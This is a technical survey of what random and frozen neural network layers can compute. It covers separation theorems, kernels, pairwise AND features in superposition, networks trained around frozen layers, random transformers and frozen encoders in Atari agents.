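The proof in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* uses two random layers. For any point $c$ and any point in the other class, some first-layer units are zero at $c$ and positive at the other point. The sum of all the units that are zero at $c$ is therefore positive throughout the other class, so a boundary separates $c$ from that class. The number of first-layer units needed grows only logarithmically with the number of points, but each $c$ has a different boundary. The second layer has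 enough random hyperplanes that, for each $c$, some separate it from the other class, and a readout combines these hyperplanes into a single boundary between the classes. The second layer needs most of the units because a random hyperplane rarely separates an entire class from any part of the other.

*Separating balls with partly random hyperplanes* (Schavemaker, 2025) calculates the exact probability that a random hyperplane separates two balls. In 2,304 dimensions, with biases between −1 and 1, the probability is about 1 in 120 for two tiny balls a distance of 1 apart. If each ball has a radius of ¼, it falls below $10^{-144}$, almost entirely because the hyperplane's direction is random. With the best direction and only the bias random, the probability for these balls is 1 in 4 in any number of dimensions.

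### Width and the geometry of the data

Real classes rarely fill the space around them, and the theorems can take advantage of this through the Gaussian width of a set $X$,

$$w(X)=\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{x\in X}\,g\cdot x$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. It measures how far the set extends in a typical direction. For a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions it is about $\sqrt n$, but for a slice of the ball in an $r$-dimensional subspace it is only about $\sqrt r$. The second theorem of Ghosal and colleagues replaces the exponent $n$ with a multiple of the squared width, and the two-layer theorem has a similar exponent. Drawing more samples from the same two low-dimensional classes therefore does not raise the required number of units.

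Large constants and poor scaling on unstructured data limit the improvement. With $R=1$ and $\delta=\tfrac12$, the multiple is 16,384 times an unspecified constant. For an unstructured cloud of $N$ points with arbitrary labels, the squared width can grow with $\log N$, and the required number of units then grows as a power of $N$. According to *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, other results need only about $N$ units in this case, up to logarithmic factors. The theorems are therefore most informative for classes with simple shapes.

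Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, avoid exponential growth by assuming that each class lies in its own $r$-dimensional subspace and that the two subspaces meet only at the origin. Exclusive-or is a special case, with one class on each diagonal of the square. Their units square the projection instead of applying a ReLU. A single squared unit already separates the four points, since its output is $(w_1+w_2)^2$ on one class and $(w_1-w_2)^2$ on the other. To separate whole subspaces, a weighted sum of squared units has to be positive on one and negative on the other. Xu and colleagues give a unit weight +1 if its random vector projects more strongly onto the first subspace and −1 otherwise. With probability at least $1-\eta$, this works for

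$$D\ge \text{const}\cdot\frac{r^3}{\sin^2\theta}\,\log\frac{r}{\eta}$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. Neither $n$ nor the number of samples appears. Counting dimensions gives a lower figure still. The two subspaces together span $2r$ dimensions, and $r(2r+1)$ random squared units can produce every quadratic function on that space. For $r=10$ that is 210 units, though the margin might be tiny.

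For ReLU units the evidence is experimental. On synthetic subspaces, the required width grew with $r$ much as it did for squared units, and the trained classifiers labelled new samples perfectly. The theorem doesn't guarantee this second result, because it shows only that a suitable boundary exists, and training on a finite sample might find a different one. Xu and colleagues also used 10,000 raw images each from Fashion-MNIST (784 pixels per image) and CIFAR-10 (3,072 values per image). Both datasets needed between 2,048 and 4,096 units for near-perfect training accuracy, despite the fourfold difference in input dimension. This fits the theory but doesn't rule out memorisation, since by Cover's count 4,096 units can separate about 8,000 points with random labels.

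Curved data can require many more units. Mukherjee and Huberman (2022), in *Why Neural Networks Work*, report a theorem by Sanjoy Dasgupta and Christopher Tosh about $D$ random threshold units, of which $k$ are active on average. If the data lie on an $m$-dimensional surface, the error in approximating a function of them is at most proportional to $(k/D)^{1/m}$. The dimension of the surrounding space again does not appear in this bound, but for $m=10$ and fixed $k$, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many units.

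### Random features and kernels

A very wide random layer is close to a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Let $h_i(x)$ be the output of unit $i$. The dot product of two output vectors, divided by the number of units, is an average over independent random units, so it approaches its expected value:

$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}h_i(x)\,h_i(y)\;\longrightarrow\;K(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,[h(x)\,h(y)]$$

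The error is typically of order $1/\sqrt D$. The function $K$ is called a kernel. A linear readout trained with a penalty on large weights depends on the outputs only through their dot products, so in the limit it classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples.

According to *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random features in 2007 for the opposite purpose, to approximate a kernel they had already chosen. A standard kernel method compares every pair of training examples, which takes a lot of computation on large datasets. In one regression setting that Ghosal and colleagues cite, about $\sqrt N\log N$ random features are enough to achieve the usual learning rate with $N$ examples.

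For ReLU units with standard normal weights and no biases, the kernel has a closed form,

$$K(x,y)=\frac{\|x\|\,\|y\|}{2\pi}\,\big[\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $y$. On the four exclusive-or points, $K$ is 1 between a point and itself, $1/\pi$ between neighbouring corners of the square and 0 between opposite corners. By symmetry, the best margin for exclusive-or is half the distance between the midpoints of the two classes:

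$$\tfrac12\sqrt{1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\approx0.30$$

The output vectors have length 1, and the same calculation for the first coordinate, $x_1$, gives a margin of 0.50. In the original plane, with the points scaled to length 1, the margins are 0 for exclusive-or and 0.71 for $x_1$. The layer makes exclusive-or linearly separable but cuts the margin of $x_1$ by almost 30%. A small disturbance to the input stays the same size relative to the vector after the layer, so a smaller disturbance is now enough to cause $x_1$ to be misread.

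### Discrimination and generalisation

Neuroscientists study the same problem in neurons that respond to mixtures of variables. In *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) distinguish discrimination, or responding differently to similar inputs, from generalisation, or responding consistently to noisy versions of the same input. They argue that the balance between the two depends on how sparse the neural activity is.

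In a layer of random threshold units, each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose noise changes an input slightly, giving it a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original. If the threshold leaves half the units active, 86% of the originally active units remain active. If it leaves only 1% active, 54% do. The higher threshold separates unrelated inputs better, since they share only 1% of their active units instead of half, but it also means that modest noise changes a larger share of the active units.

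*Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* applies a similar calculation to the locust's sense of smell, where about 800 neurons feed about 50,000. Activity patterns that start close together move closer, while those that start far apart move farther apart. The firing threshold sets the sharp boundary between these outcomes. Noise also seems to disrupt mixed responses, which depend on combinations of variables, before it disrupts responses to single variables. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found this in a model of prefrontal cortex, where increasing input noise reduced the number of units with mixed responses faster than the number that responded to single variables. The model's performance fell along with the number of mixed-response units.

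### Testing a readout across conditions

A readout that tolerates noise can still fail when another feature changes. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They recorded neurons in monkeys performing a task with several variables, and defined abstraction by how well a decoder trained under some task conditions works under others.

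On the four points, one can train a readout of $x_1$ where $x_2=1$ and test it where $x_2=-1$. The simplest readout direction is the difference between the two training outputs. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the kernel's values between a point and itself, neighbouring corners and opposite corners. The readings are $\pm(a-b)$ on the training points and $\pm(b-c)$ on the new ones, so the share of the signal that carries over is

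$$\rho=\frac{b-c}{a-b}$$

For threshold units with a fraction $f\le\tfrac12$ active, $a=f$, $b=f^2$ and $c=0$, so $\rho=f/(1-f)$. The values in the table are for very wide layers with no biases other than the shared threshold, and with output vectors scaled to length 1.

| Representation | Margin for exclusive-or | Signal for $x_1$ that carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0 | 100% |
| Threshold units, half active | 0 | 100% |
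| ReLU units | 0.30 | 47% |
| Threshold units, 10% active | 0.45 | 11% |
| Threshold units, 1% active | 0.49 | 1% |

Even the 1% in the last row would be enough for correct answers in an infinitely wide layer without noise, but it is mostly lost in a layer of 1,000 units. About ten units are active at each corner, and two neighbouring corners share at least one active unit in only about one layer in ten, so the readout usually gives 0 for both new points. A readout of exclusive-or does worse. Exclusive-or and $x_1$ divide the points in the same way where $x_2=1$, so a readout trained there on exclusive-or is the same as one trained on $x_1$. It misclassifies both points where $x_2=-1$ whenever any of its signal carries over.

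*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* uses random mixing as its model of a code that discriminates well but generalises badly, and a structured, low-dimensional code as its model of one that generalises well but discriminates badly. The two columns of the table are linked, because the share $\rho$ is also the cosine between the change in the output when $x_1$ flips at $x_2=1$ and the change when it flips at $x_2=-1$. If these changes were identical, the two exclusive-or classes would have the same midpoint and no linear boundary could separate them. So no layer can make exclusive-or linearly separable while keeping the effect of $x_1$ exactly constant.

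However, a small departure from constancy is enough to make exclusive-or linearly separable. Adding a third coordinate of $0.3\,x_1x_2$ to the four points slightly raises two opposite corners of the square and lowers the other two. Exclusive-or then has a margin of 0.21, and 83% of the signal for $x_1$ still carries over across conditions. Bernardi and colleagues found a comparable combination in hippocampus, prefrontal cortex and simulated networks, where several variables passed the cross-condition test and a linear classifier could also decode many others.

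A random layer separates a property without disentangling it when a single linear boundary works across all the training conditions, but changing the property shifts the activations in very different directions depending on the condition. Accuracy on held-out inputs from the same mixture of conditions does not reveal this, so the test must use conditions left out of training entirely.

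## Random layers compute combinations of features without training

One random ReLU unit was enough to separate exclusive-or for two features. The number of pairs grows quickly with more features, from 4,950 for a hundred features to about 500 billion for a million. A random layer can make a function of every pair readable at once. Hänni and colleagues study this through a task they call universal AND. The inputs are $m$ features, each 0 or 1, with at most $k$ active. A linear read-off from the outputs of a single ReLU layer has to recover the AND of every pair to within ε.

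### Random subsets instead of one neuron per pair

The direct solution gives each pair of features its own neuron, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i+f_j-1)$. This is exact, but almost all the neurons output zero on any given input.

Hänni and colleagues let the pairs share neurons instead. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and connects with weight 1 to a random subset of the features, so it is active only if at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features $i$ and $j$, one averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

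Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each connects to any given feature with probability 5%. Features $i$ and $j$ then share about 25 neurons, and a third feature typically connects to one or two of those. If all three features are active, most of the 25 neurons output 1 and one or two output 2, so their average output is about 1.05. If only $i$ and the third feature are active, the average is about 0.05. A third feature might by chance connect to five of the 25 neurons, which would raise the error to 0.2. The proof uses more neurons and sparser connections to make such errors negligible.

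For a fixed $k$, the resulting width is proportional to $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$. This width grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but the formula isn't useful for choosing practical sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that $(\log_2 m)^8$ is already about 25 billion for a million features.

### Reading an AND from Gaussian weights

The random subsets still require weights and a bias chosen for the task. In Theorem 3 of Hänni and colleagues, the weights are instead drawn independently from a normal distribution and the biases are zero. For a fixed $k$, the width again only has to grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ times a power of $\log m$.

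Let $w_{ui}$ be the weight from feature $i$ to neuron $u$, and let $h_u$ be the neuron's output. The read-off adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for $i$ and $j$ have the same sign, and subtracts the others:

$$R_{ij}=\frac1D\sum_{u=1}^{D}\operatorname{sign}(w_{ui}w_{uj})\,h_u,\qquad h_u=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} w_{ul}f_l\Big)$$

A final rescaling makes the expected reading 1 when both features are active.

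The idea comes from neurons that square their weighted sum instead of applying a ReLU, which makes the calculation easier. The output of such a neuron contains the term $2w_{ui}w_{uj}f_if_j$. Multiplying the output by $w_{ui}w_{uj}$ and averaging over random weights of variance 1 leaves exactly $2f_if_j$, twice the AND of the two features, because every other term averages to zero. A ReLU is also nonlinear, so it produces a similar term, and its output can be multiplied by the sign of $w_{ui}w_{uj}$ instead of the product.

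With weights of variance 1 and no other active features, the expected values are:

| Active features | Average output where signs agree | Average output where signs differ | Expected reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only $i$ | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0 |
| $i$ and $j$ | 0.798 | 0.330 | 0.234 |

When only $i$ is active, the sign of the weight for $j$ has no effect on the output, so the two groups cancel. When both are active, the weights reinforce each other in half the neurons and partly cancel in the other half. The expected reading is half the difference between the two averages, because each group contains half the neurons.

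Any particular layer differs from these averages by chance. The standard deviation of a single neuron's contribution is 0.97 with both features active and 0.71 with one, and averaging over $D$ neurons divides it by $\sqrt D$. For $D=1{,}000$, the reading has mean 0.234 and standard deviation 0.031 with both features active, and mean 0 and standard deviation 0.022 with one. A threshold halfway between the two means is 3.8 standard deviations from the first and 5.2 from the second. A layer of 1,000 untrained neurons is therefore very likely to give the right answer for a single pair.

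Reading every pair is harder. If exactly two of 100 features are active, the readout should be 1 for one pair and 0 for the other 4,949. The noise on an absent pair is now about 0.032, and by a normal approximation about 1 in 9,000 absent pairs exceeds the threshold, which gives roughly one false positive for every two inputs.

For 100 features, about 2,400 neurons would reduce the expected number of mistakes to 0.1, counted over all pairs and all possible inputs with two active features. The direct solution needs 4,950 neurons. For 1,000 features, the estimate is 3,800 neurons, compared with about 500,000 for the direct solution, and for a million features it is 7,800, compared with about 500 billion. In this very sparse case, a random layer can make far more ANDs readable than it has neurons.

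### What other active features cost

The estimates change sharply when more features are active. Each additional active feature adds a random weight to every neuron's sum. If these background weights push the sum far from zero, the neuron is either off or in the ReLU's linear range, regardless of which of the two features are present. In both cases, its contribution to the AND cancels on average. Only neurons whose background sum is close to zero contribute, and their share falls roughly as $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of active features.

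For $k$ active features including $i$ and $j$, integration by parts gives the expected reading exactly:

$$\mu_k=\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\left[2\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{k-1}}-\sqrt k\,\arcsin\frac{1}{k-1}\right]$$

This is close to $0.25/\sqrt k$ when $k$ is large. The noise on an absent pair grows to $\sqrt{k/2D}$. The last column of the table uses a threshold of half the expected reading for each $k$.

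| Active features, 1,000 neurons | Expected reading, pair present | Noise, pair absent | Absent pairs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.234 | 0.032 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.039 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.122 | 0.050 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.071 | 28% |

With ten active features, the signal barely exceeds the noise. Restoring the signal-to-noise ratio found with two active features would take about 39,000 neurons, and in general the width has to grow as $k^2$. The theorem doesn't show this growth because it treats $k$ as a constant.

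Giving each pair of features its own threshold unit reduces the number of dimensions needed for random inputs. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store features along random directions in $n$ dimensions. Each unit adds the readings of its two features, which would total 0, 1 or 2 without interference, and compares the total with a threshold such as 3/2. When $m$ is vastly larger than $k$, the stored vector needs between $2k\log m$ and $16k\log m$ dimensions for random inputs. This is proportional to $k$ instead of $k^2$, but the method uses one nonlinear unit per pair. If an adversary who knows the directions chooses the active features, the number of dimensions needed rises to the order of $k^2\log m$.

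The range from 2 to 16 depends partly on where the thresholds lie and what counts as success. Errors come in bursts, because one feature's unusually high reading can affect every pair that includes it. In an extreme simulation with $1024^{64}$ features, Li and colleagues found no errors in any of 4,096 random draws, although the expected number of errors per draw was about $3\times10^{19}$. The average is that high because extremely rare draws have enormous numbers of errors.

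### Inputs in superposition

Theorem 3 assumes that each feature arrives on its own input coordinate. In a real network, later layers receive features in superposition, and the two constructions handle such inputs differently.

The neurons built from random subsets have to read individual features first. Even an inactive feature then reads slightly above or below zero, and each neuron adds up such errors over its whole subset, so the total number of features matters much more. Theorem 2 of Hänni and colleagues puts the width at $\sqrt m/\varepsilon^2$, up to powers of $\log m$. (The paper's abstract gives $m^{2/3}$ instead.)

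A Gaussian layer can combine features without first reading them individually. Multiplying a feature direction $\phi_i$ of length one by a Gaussian matrix gives one normally distributed number per neuron, just as if the feature had its own input coordinate. The numbers for two features have correlation $\phi_i\cdot\phi_j$, which is close to zero when the directions are nearly orthogonal. Inactive features add nothing to the activation vector, so they don't affect the neurons' sums. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ neurons can make all the pairwise ANDs readable even if the number of features is any fixed power of $d$, provided that $k$ is fixed and $d$ is large enough.

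Overlap between the two directions causes an error that averaging over more neurons does not remove. If only $i$ is active and $\phi_i\cdot\phi_j=0.1$, the expected reading is 0.04, or 17% of the signal from a true pair. At the typical overlap of 0.02 in 2,304 dimensions, the error is about 3% of that signal.

The detailed theorem also requires activation vectors of nearly constant length, because the right scale for a read-off depends on how many features are active. In the expected readings above, a read-off scaled to give 1 with two active features gives only 0.52 with five. Hänni and colleagues add two layers that bring all the vectors to about the same length.

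### Binary features and thin margins

Every result so far assumes that features are sparse and either present or absent. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a large fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and their theory doesn't cover continuous features.

Combining features can be harder when they are only weakly represented. Their theorem on this uses the example of a square of points $(x_1,x_2)$, where one feature is present if $x_1>0$ and the other if $x_2>0$. When $x_2>0$, two points on opposite sides of the line $x_1=0$ have ANDs of 0 and 1, but they can be so close together that a ReLU layer with finite weights gives them nearly the same output. Therefore no such layer, random or designed, can give the AND an ε-linear representation for any ε below ½.

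The square doesn't show the theorem's full claim that a linear probe may be unable to find the AND at all, because four ReLU units can compute the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is positive exactly when both features are present. Changing the second condition to $x_2\ge0$ does give a valid example, because a continuous output cannot exclude the points on one boundary and include those on the other. But this example depends on points exactly on the boundary, so thin margins are the more practical concern.

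### Training with a frozen random layer

The theorem uses a readout built from known weights. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) found that a trained readout reaches much the same rule in a toy model of universal AND. The standard model has 100 input features, 1,000 ReLU neurons, and a linear readout for every pair of features. Each feature has its own input coordinate, and exactly three features are active in each input. Because most pairs are inactive on most inputs, Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active features counted equally.

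When Newgas trained both layers, the first layer's weights settled on two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of them and −0.25 for the rest. Which weight took which value appeared random. For any pair of features, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, their outputs are:

| Active features | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
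|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| only $i$ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| only $j$ | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| $i$ and $j$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying the result by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. This follows the rule from Theorem 3 of adding where the signs agree and subtracting where they differ. Other combinations of the four groups give other functions of the pair, including exclusive-or.

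Newgas then froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. With 10,000 neurons, the trained readout weights had a similar pattern. Training the first layer as well reduced the loss, but the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Newgas suggests that the whole study could instead be read as showing that sparse binary features stored along sufficiently random directions already allow a linear readout of any Boolean circuit, with some error.

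Newgas estimates that the variance of the learned circuit's reading is proportional to $k^2/D$, and dividing the Gaussian layer's noise by its expected reading gives the same dependence. Under the same approximations, a dense circuit outperforms the sparse random subsets when few features are active, because every neuron contributes to every pair, so there are more outputs to average. The learned circuit was dense even when the layer was wide enough to give each pair its own neuron.

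The similarity between trained and frozen layers may be specific to tasks like this one, where every pair matters equally and there are plenty of neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 continuous features. The trained network used a different set of five to seven neurons for each feature. Replacing these sets with random ones, and refitting only three numbers that set the weights, at most doubled the loss. A plain random network had 56 times the trained network's loss, twice the loss from computing half of the features perfectly and ignoring the rest. In this task, the neurons for each feature could be chosen at random as long as the weights were not arbitrary.

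A fixed random matrix also produced a misleading result in an earlier version of this toy model. The network appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons, because its loss was lower than if it had computed only half the functions. According to Shi and colleagues, later work traced this advantage to the random matrix that embedded the features. Its directions overlapped slightly, which added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and the advantage disappeared when that mixture was removed.

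### Readable ANDs and learned ANDs

Being able to read an AND from a layer is weak evidence that training put it there. With three active features and 1,000 random neurons, the simple sign read-off explains about 79% of the variance of an AND on a sample where half of the inputs contain both of the AND's features. Hänni and colleagues give 80% as an example of a high score that may still not be strong evidence that a model uses a concept. They apply the same caution to features that sparse autoencoders find.

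In their survey, Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a computed feature exists and whether the model uses it. Theorem 3 shows that an AND probe can detect functions already available in random activations, so showing that a trained model relies on one requires evidence from the model's later computation. Newgas's frozen layer supports this at a finite size, with a trained readout. Neither result shows that the ANDs readable in a real language model are accidental, because training may strengthen the useful ones.

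Training a network to compute particular ANDs can leave a recognizable pattern in its weights. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on Boolean formulas. The two inputs to a required AND tended to share a set of neurons, with weights of matching sign, and each neuron in the set computed a soft version of the AND. These patterns appeared much more often than expected by chance. The weights of a Gaussian layer are drawn the same way for every pair of inputs, so they don't favor particular ANDs.

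The other kind of evidence comes from changing the activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked the features of a trained model by how much a probe relies on them and, separately, by how much they affect the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Removing features that ranked high on both changed the model's answers far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

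## Networks trained around a frozen random layer

A random layer inside a working network usually has trained layers around it. The earlier layers can change its inputs, and the later layers can change how the network uses its outputs. When such a network performs well, the random layer may have separated the features, or the trained layers may have adapted to it.

### What the layers before and after can learn

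Training starts from the output and works backwards, calculating how much the error $L$ would change if each number in the network changed slightly. Suppose a trained layer produces a vector $u$, the frozen layer computes $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ru)$ with a random matrix $R$, and later layers use $h$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=R^{\top}S\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each frozen unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Freezing only stops the optimiser from updating $R$. The error signal still passes through it, so the layers before it keep learning.

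A layer after the frozen one can only combine the outputs it gets, whereas a layer before it can choose the inputs. Take two frozen ReLU units with weights (0.9, −0.4) and (0.3, 0.8), and apply them to exclusive-or. The two points whose signs agree give outputs of (0.5, 1.1) and (0, 0), and the other two give (1.3, 0) and (0, 0.5). The line segments joining the members of each class cross, so no linear readout of these outputs can separate the classes. Now add a trained linear layer in front, which learns

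$$u=\Big(\tfrac{10}{21}(x_1+x_2),\;-\tfrac{10}{7}(x_1+x_2)\Big)$$

The same frozen units then output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$. Their sum is 2 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ, so the classes are separable. The trained layer has cancelled the random weights, which a linear layer can do exactly for almost any random matrix with no more rows than columns. If the frozen layer is wider than its input, or a nonlinearity comes between the trained and frozen layers, the trained layer can usually cancel the random weights only partly.

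The earliest networks of this kind put the random layer first, with no trained layers before it. In Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, fixed random connections ran from light sensors to a layer of association units, and training changed only the weights after them. Extreme learning machines, which Guang-Bin Huang and colleagues described in the 2000s, also keep a random hidden layer fixed and fit only the output weights. Reservoir computing does the same with a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another. It grew out of Herbert Jaeger's echo state networks and the liquid state machines of Wolfgang Maass and colleagues. In 2020, Sheng Shen and colleagues alternated frozen and trained layers and, according to Coil and Cheney, extended the word "reservoir" to any network with frozen layers.

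In *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018) froze most of a deep image network at its random initial weights and varied which part they trained. After ten passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a wide residual network reached 37% accuracy when they trained only its final layer and 76% when they trained only a middle block. These parts differ in size as well as position, since the middle block has over a million weights and the final layer fewer than ten thousand. In a second architecture, DenseNet, the gap was much smaller (69% against 73%), and on the hundred-class CIFAR-100 the final layer did best. Every version also trained the network's normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift each filter's output, and training these alone gave 61% in DenseNet.

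### Why freezing a layer can improve a classifier

Coil and Cheney built plain, fully connected networks from blocks of three layers, with a frozen layer between two trained ones. The standard version has two blocks. Its trained layers have 64 neurons for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 256 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its frozen layers are twice as wide. For each setting, Coil and Cheney trained 25 of these networks and 25 of the same shape with no frozen layers. They fitted their least-squares probe to each hidden layer on the training images and scored it on the test images, where its scores correlate closely with those of the usual trained probe ($r^2=0.86$).

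| Setting | Test accuracy, frozen layers | Test accuracy, all trained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, base width 32 | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| CIFAR-10, base width 1,024 | 46.4% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, five blocks | 46.9% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, frozen layers first | 43.8% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-100, base width 256 | 18.3% | 16.4% |
| MNIST, base width 64 | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, frozen layers first | 92.4% | 98.0% |

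Freezing helped mainly in networks with more capacity than they needed. On MNIST it did not help in most settings, but it rescued very deep networks that otherwise trained badly. In most of the CIFAR settings where it improved test accuracy, it also reduced training accuracy.

Separability rose between the first trained layer and the first frozen one even when the frozen layer had only a quarter or half as many neurons. This counts against a common earlier explanation, based on Cover's theorem, that freezing helps because the frozen layer sends the data into more dimensions. Coil and Cheney suggest that the trained layers adapt to use the frozen ones. They also write that networks with narrow frozen layers benefited from freezing, but their accuracy tables give this little support. On CIFAR-10, a quarter-width frozen layer lowered test accuracy by a percentage point and a half-width one made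 no difference. The only gain was a small one, from the half-width layer on CIFAR-100.

Cover's count gives another reason to doubt the explanation. A frozen layer of 512 units can separate about 1,000 points with arbitrary labels, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Any separability at these sizes has to come from regularities in the images, which are not part of the theorem.

The theorem doesn't explain faster training either. Coil and Cheney also sped up learning by freezing individual weights at random throughout the network, which adds no dimensions. After three passes through CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 41.2% with nothing frozen, 42.4% with half of all weights frozen and 42.6% with whole layers frozen.

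Coil and Cheney propose two other mechanisms. Freezing may act as a regulariser, limiting overfitting because frozen weights cannot fit the quirks of the training set. It may also smooth the loss landscape, the surface that training descends, so that a deep network trains more like a shallow one. The evidence for regularisation is indirect. The advantage of freezing mostly vanished or reversed when the networks also used a standard regulariser, as one would expect if both limit overfitting. With batch normalisation, for example, fully trained networks reached 51.5% on CIFAR-10 and those with frozen layers 50.8%, both higher than any result from freezing alone. Coil and Cheney leave the second mechanism for future work.

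The best evidence that the trained layers adapt comes from putting the frozen layers first, which reduced test accuracy on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, training accuracy rose from 88% to 95%, so the later layers could fit the training images from random features but generalised worse. If a random layer separated the classes well by itself, it should not have needed a trained layer before it.

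### Random transformers with trained embeddings

In a transformer, the architecture used for language models, an embedding table turns each token into a vector, layers of attention and feedforward units process the vectors, and an unembedding table turns the result into a prediction. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze all the layers at random values and trained only the embedding and unembedding tables. They used two layers of width 1,024 and four tasks: adding modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the input, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. The accompanying table gives median test accuracy over ten random networks.

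| Task | Only output table trained | Only input tables trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Finding a value | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

Training only the output table, as in classic reservoir computing, fails on three of the four tasks because a linear readout cannot extract the answer from what the random layers compute on random embeddings. Training the input embeddings solves two of these tasks, while modular addition requires training both tables. The random layers still do part of the computation, since tokens at different positions can interact only through them.

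Zhong and Andreas call their explanation subspace selection, meaning that the trained embeddings steer the activations into a few directions in which the random layers already do something close to the task. In modular addition, the ten main directions accounted for 73% of the variance of the embeddings, compared with 42% in a fully trained network. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only about 3%, so the low-dimensional computation was still spread over many neurons. In the value-finding task, however, the fully trained network had more concentrated variance after both layers.

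Random transformers, in which only the embeddings are trained, work poorly when a task needs many dimensions or requires storing a lot of information. With a width of 16, a random transformer got 1.3% of modular additions right, while a fully trained one got 97%. At width 128, a random transformer memorised 5% of a table of 262,144 arbitrary facts, and a fully trained one memorised 81%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32.

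Later work has narrowed down which parts can stay random. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) freezes only the query and key weights, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others, and trains the rest. These models still form specialised circuits and do well at language modelling. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares frozen random layers with frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a trained language model. On copying, the random layers scored about 0.28 and 0.31 in two runs, where lower is better, and the trained layers scored 0.18. On addition, the random layers scored 0.38 and the trained layers 0.21. Adapting the surrounding parts did not close the gap in either task.

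### Images decoded from random encoders

In *Decoding Projections From Frozen Random Weights in Autoencoders*, Thomas, Ramani and colleagues (2025) use a frozen random encoder to compress an image into a short vector, and train a decoder to rebuild the image from it. Across three datasets, six vector lengths and 28 ways of initialising the weights, the vectors captured the broad structure of the images. They therefore recommend random encoders as baselines.

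Only the decoder is trained, but it is nonlinear and can learn what typical images look like. Its success is therefore evidence that the random vectors keep information, but this is a much weaker result than showing that a linear probe can read a feature from them. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) reports that decoders rebuilt images better from an untrained classifier than from a trained one, though worse than from an encoder trained for reconstruction. Random projections roughly preserve distances between images, while training a classifier discards details that do not help tell the classes apart. Improving separation can therefore make reconstruction worse.

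### Frozen encoders in Atari agents

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, froze the visual part of agents that learn Atari games from the score. Three random convolutional layers turn the last four screens (28,224 pixel values) into 3,136 numbers. These feed a trained layer of 64 ReLU units, and then more trained layers that choose an action and estimate future rewards. Norton counted one of the 64 units as active if its average output exceeded 0.01.

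| Game | Norton's estimate of its variables | Active units, frozen encoder | Active units, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | about 5 | 1–3 | 58–64 |
| Pong, sticky actions | about 5 | 5–11 | 63–64 |
| Breakout | about 20 | 17–26 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders | 40 or more | 42 | 61 |
| Freeway | 10–15 | 2–5 | 49–64 |

With sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. Norton concluded that the number of active units rises with the complexity of the task. On this interpretation, a random encoder exposes a limited number of useful directions, and training activates one unit for each.

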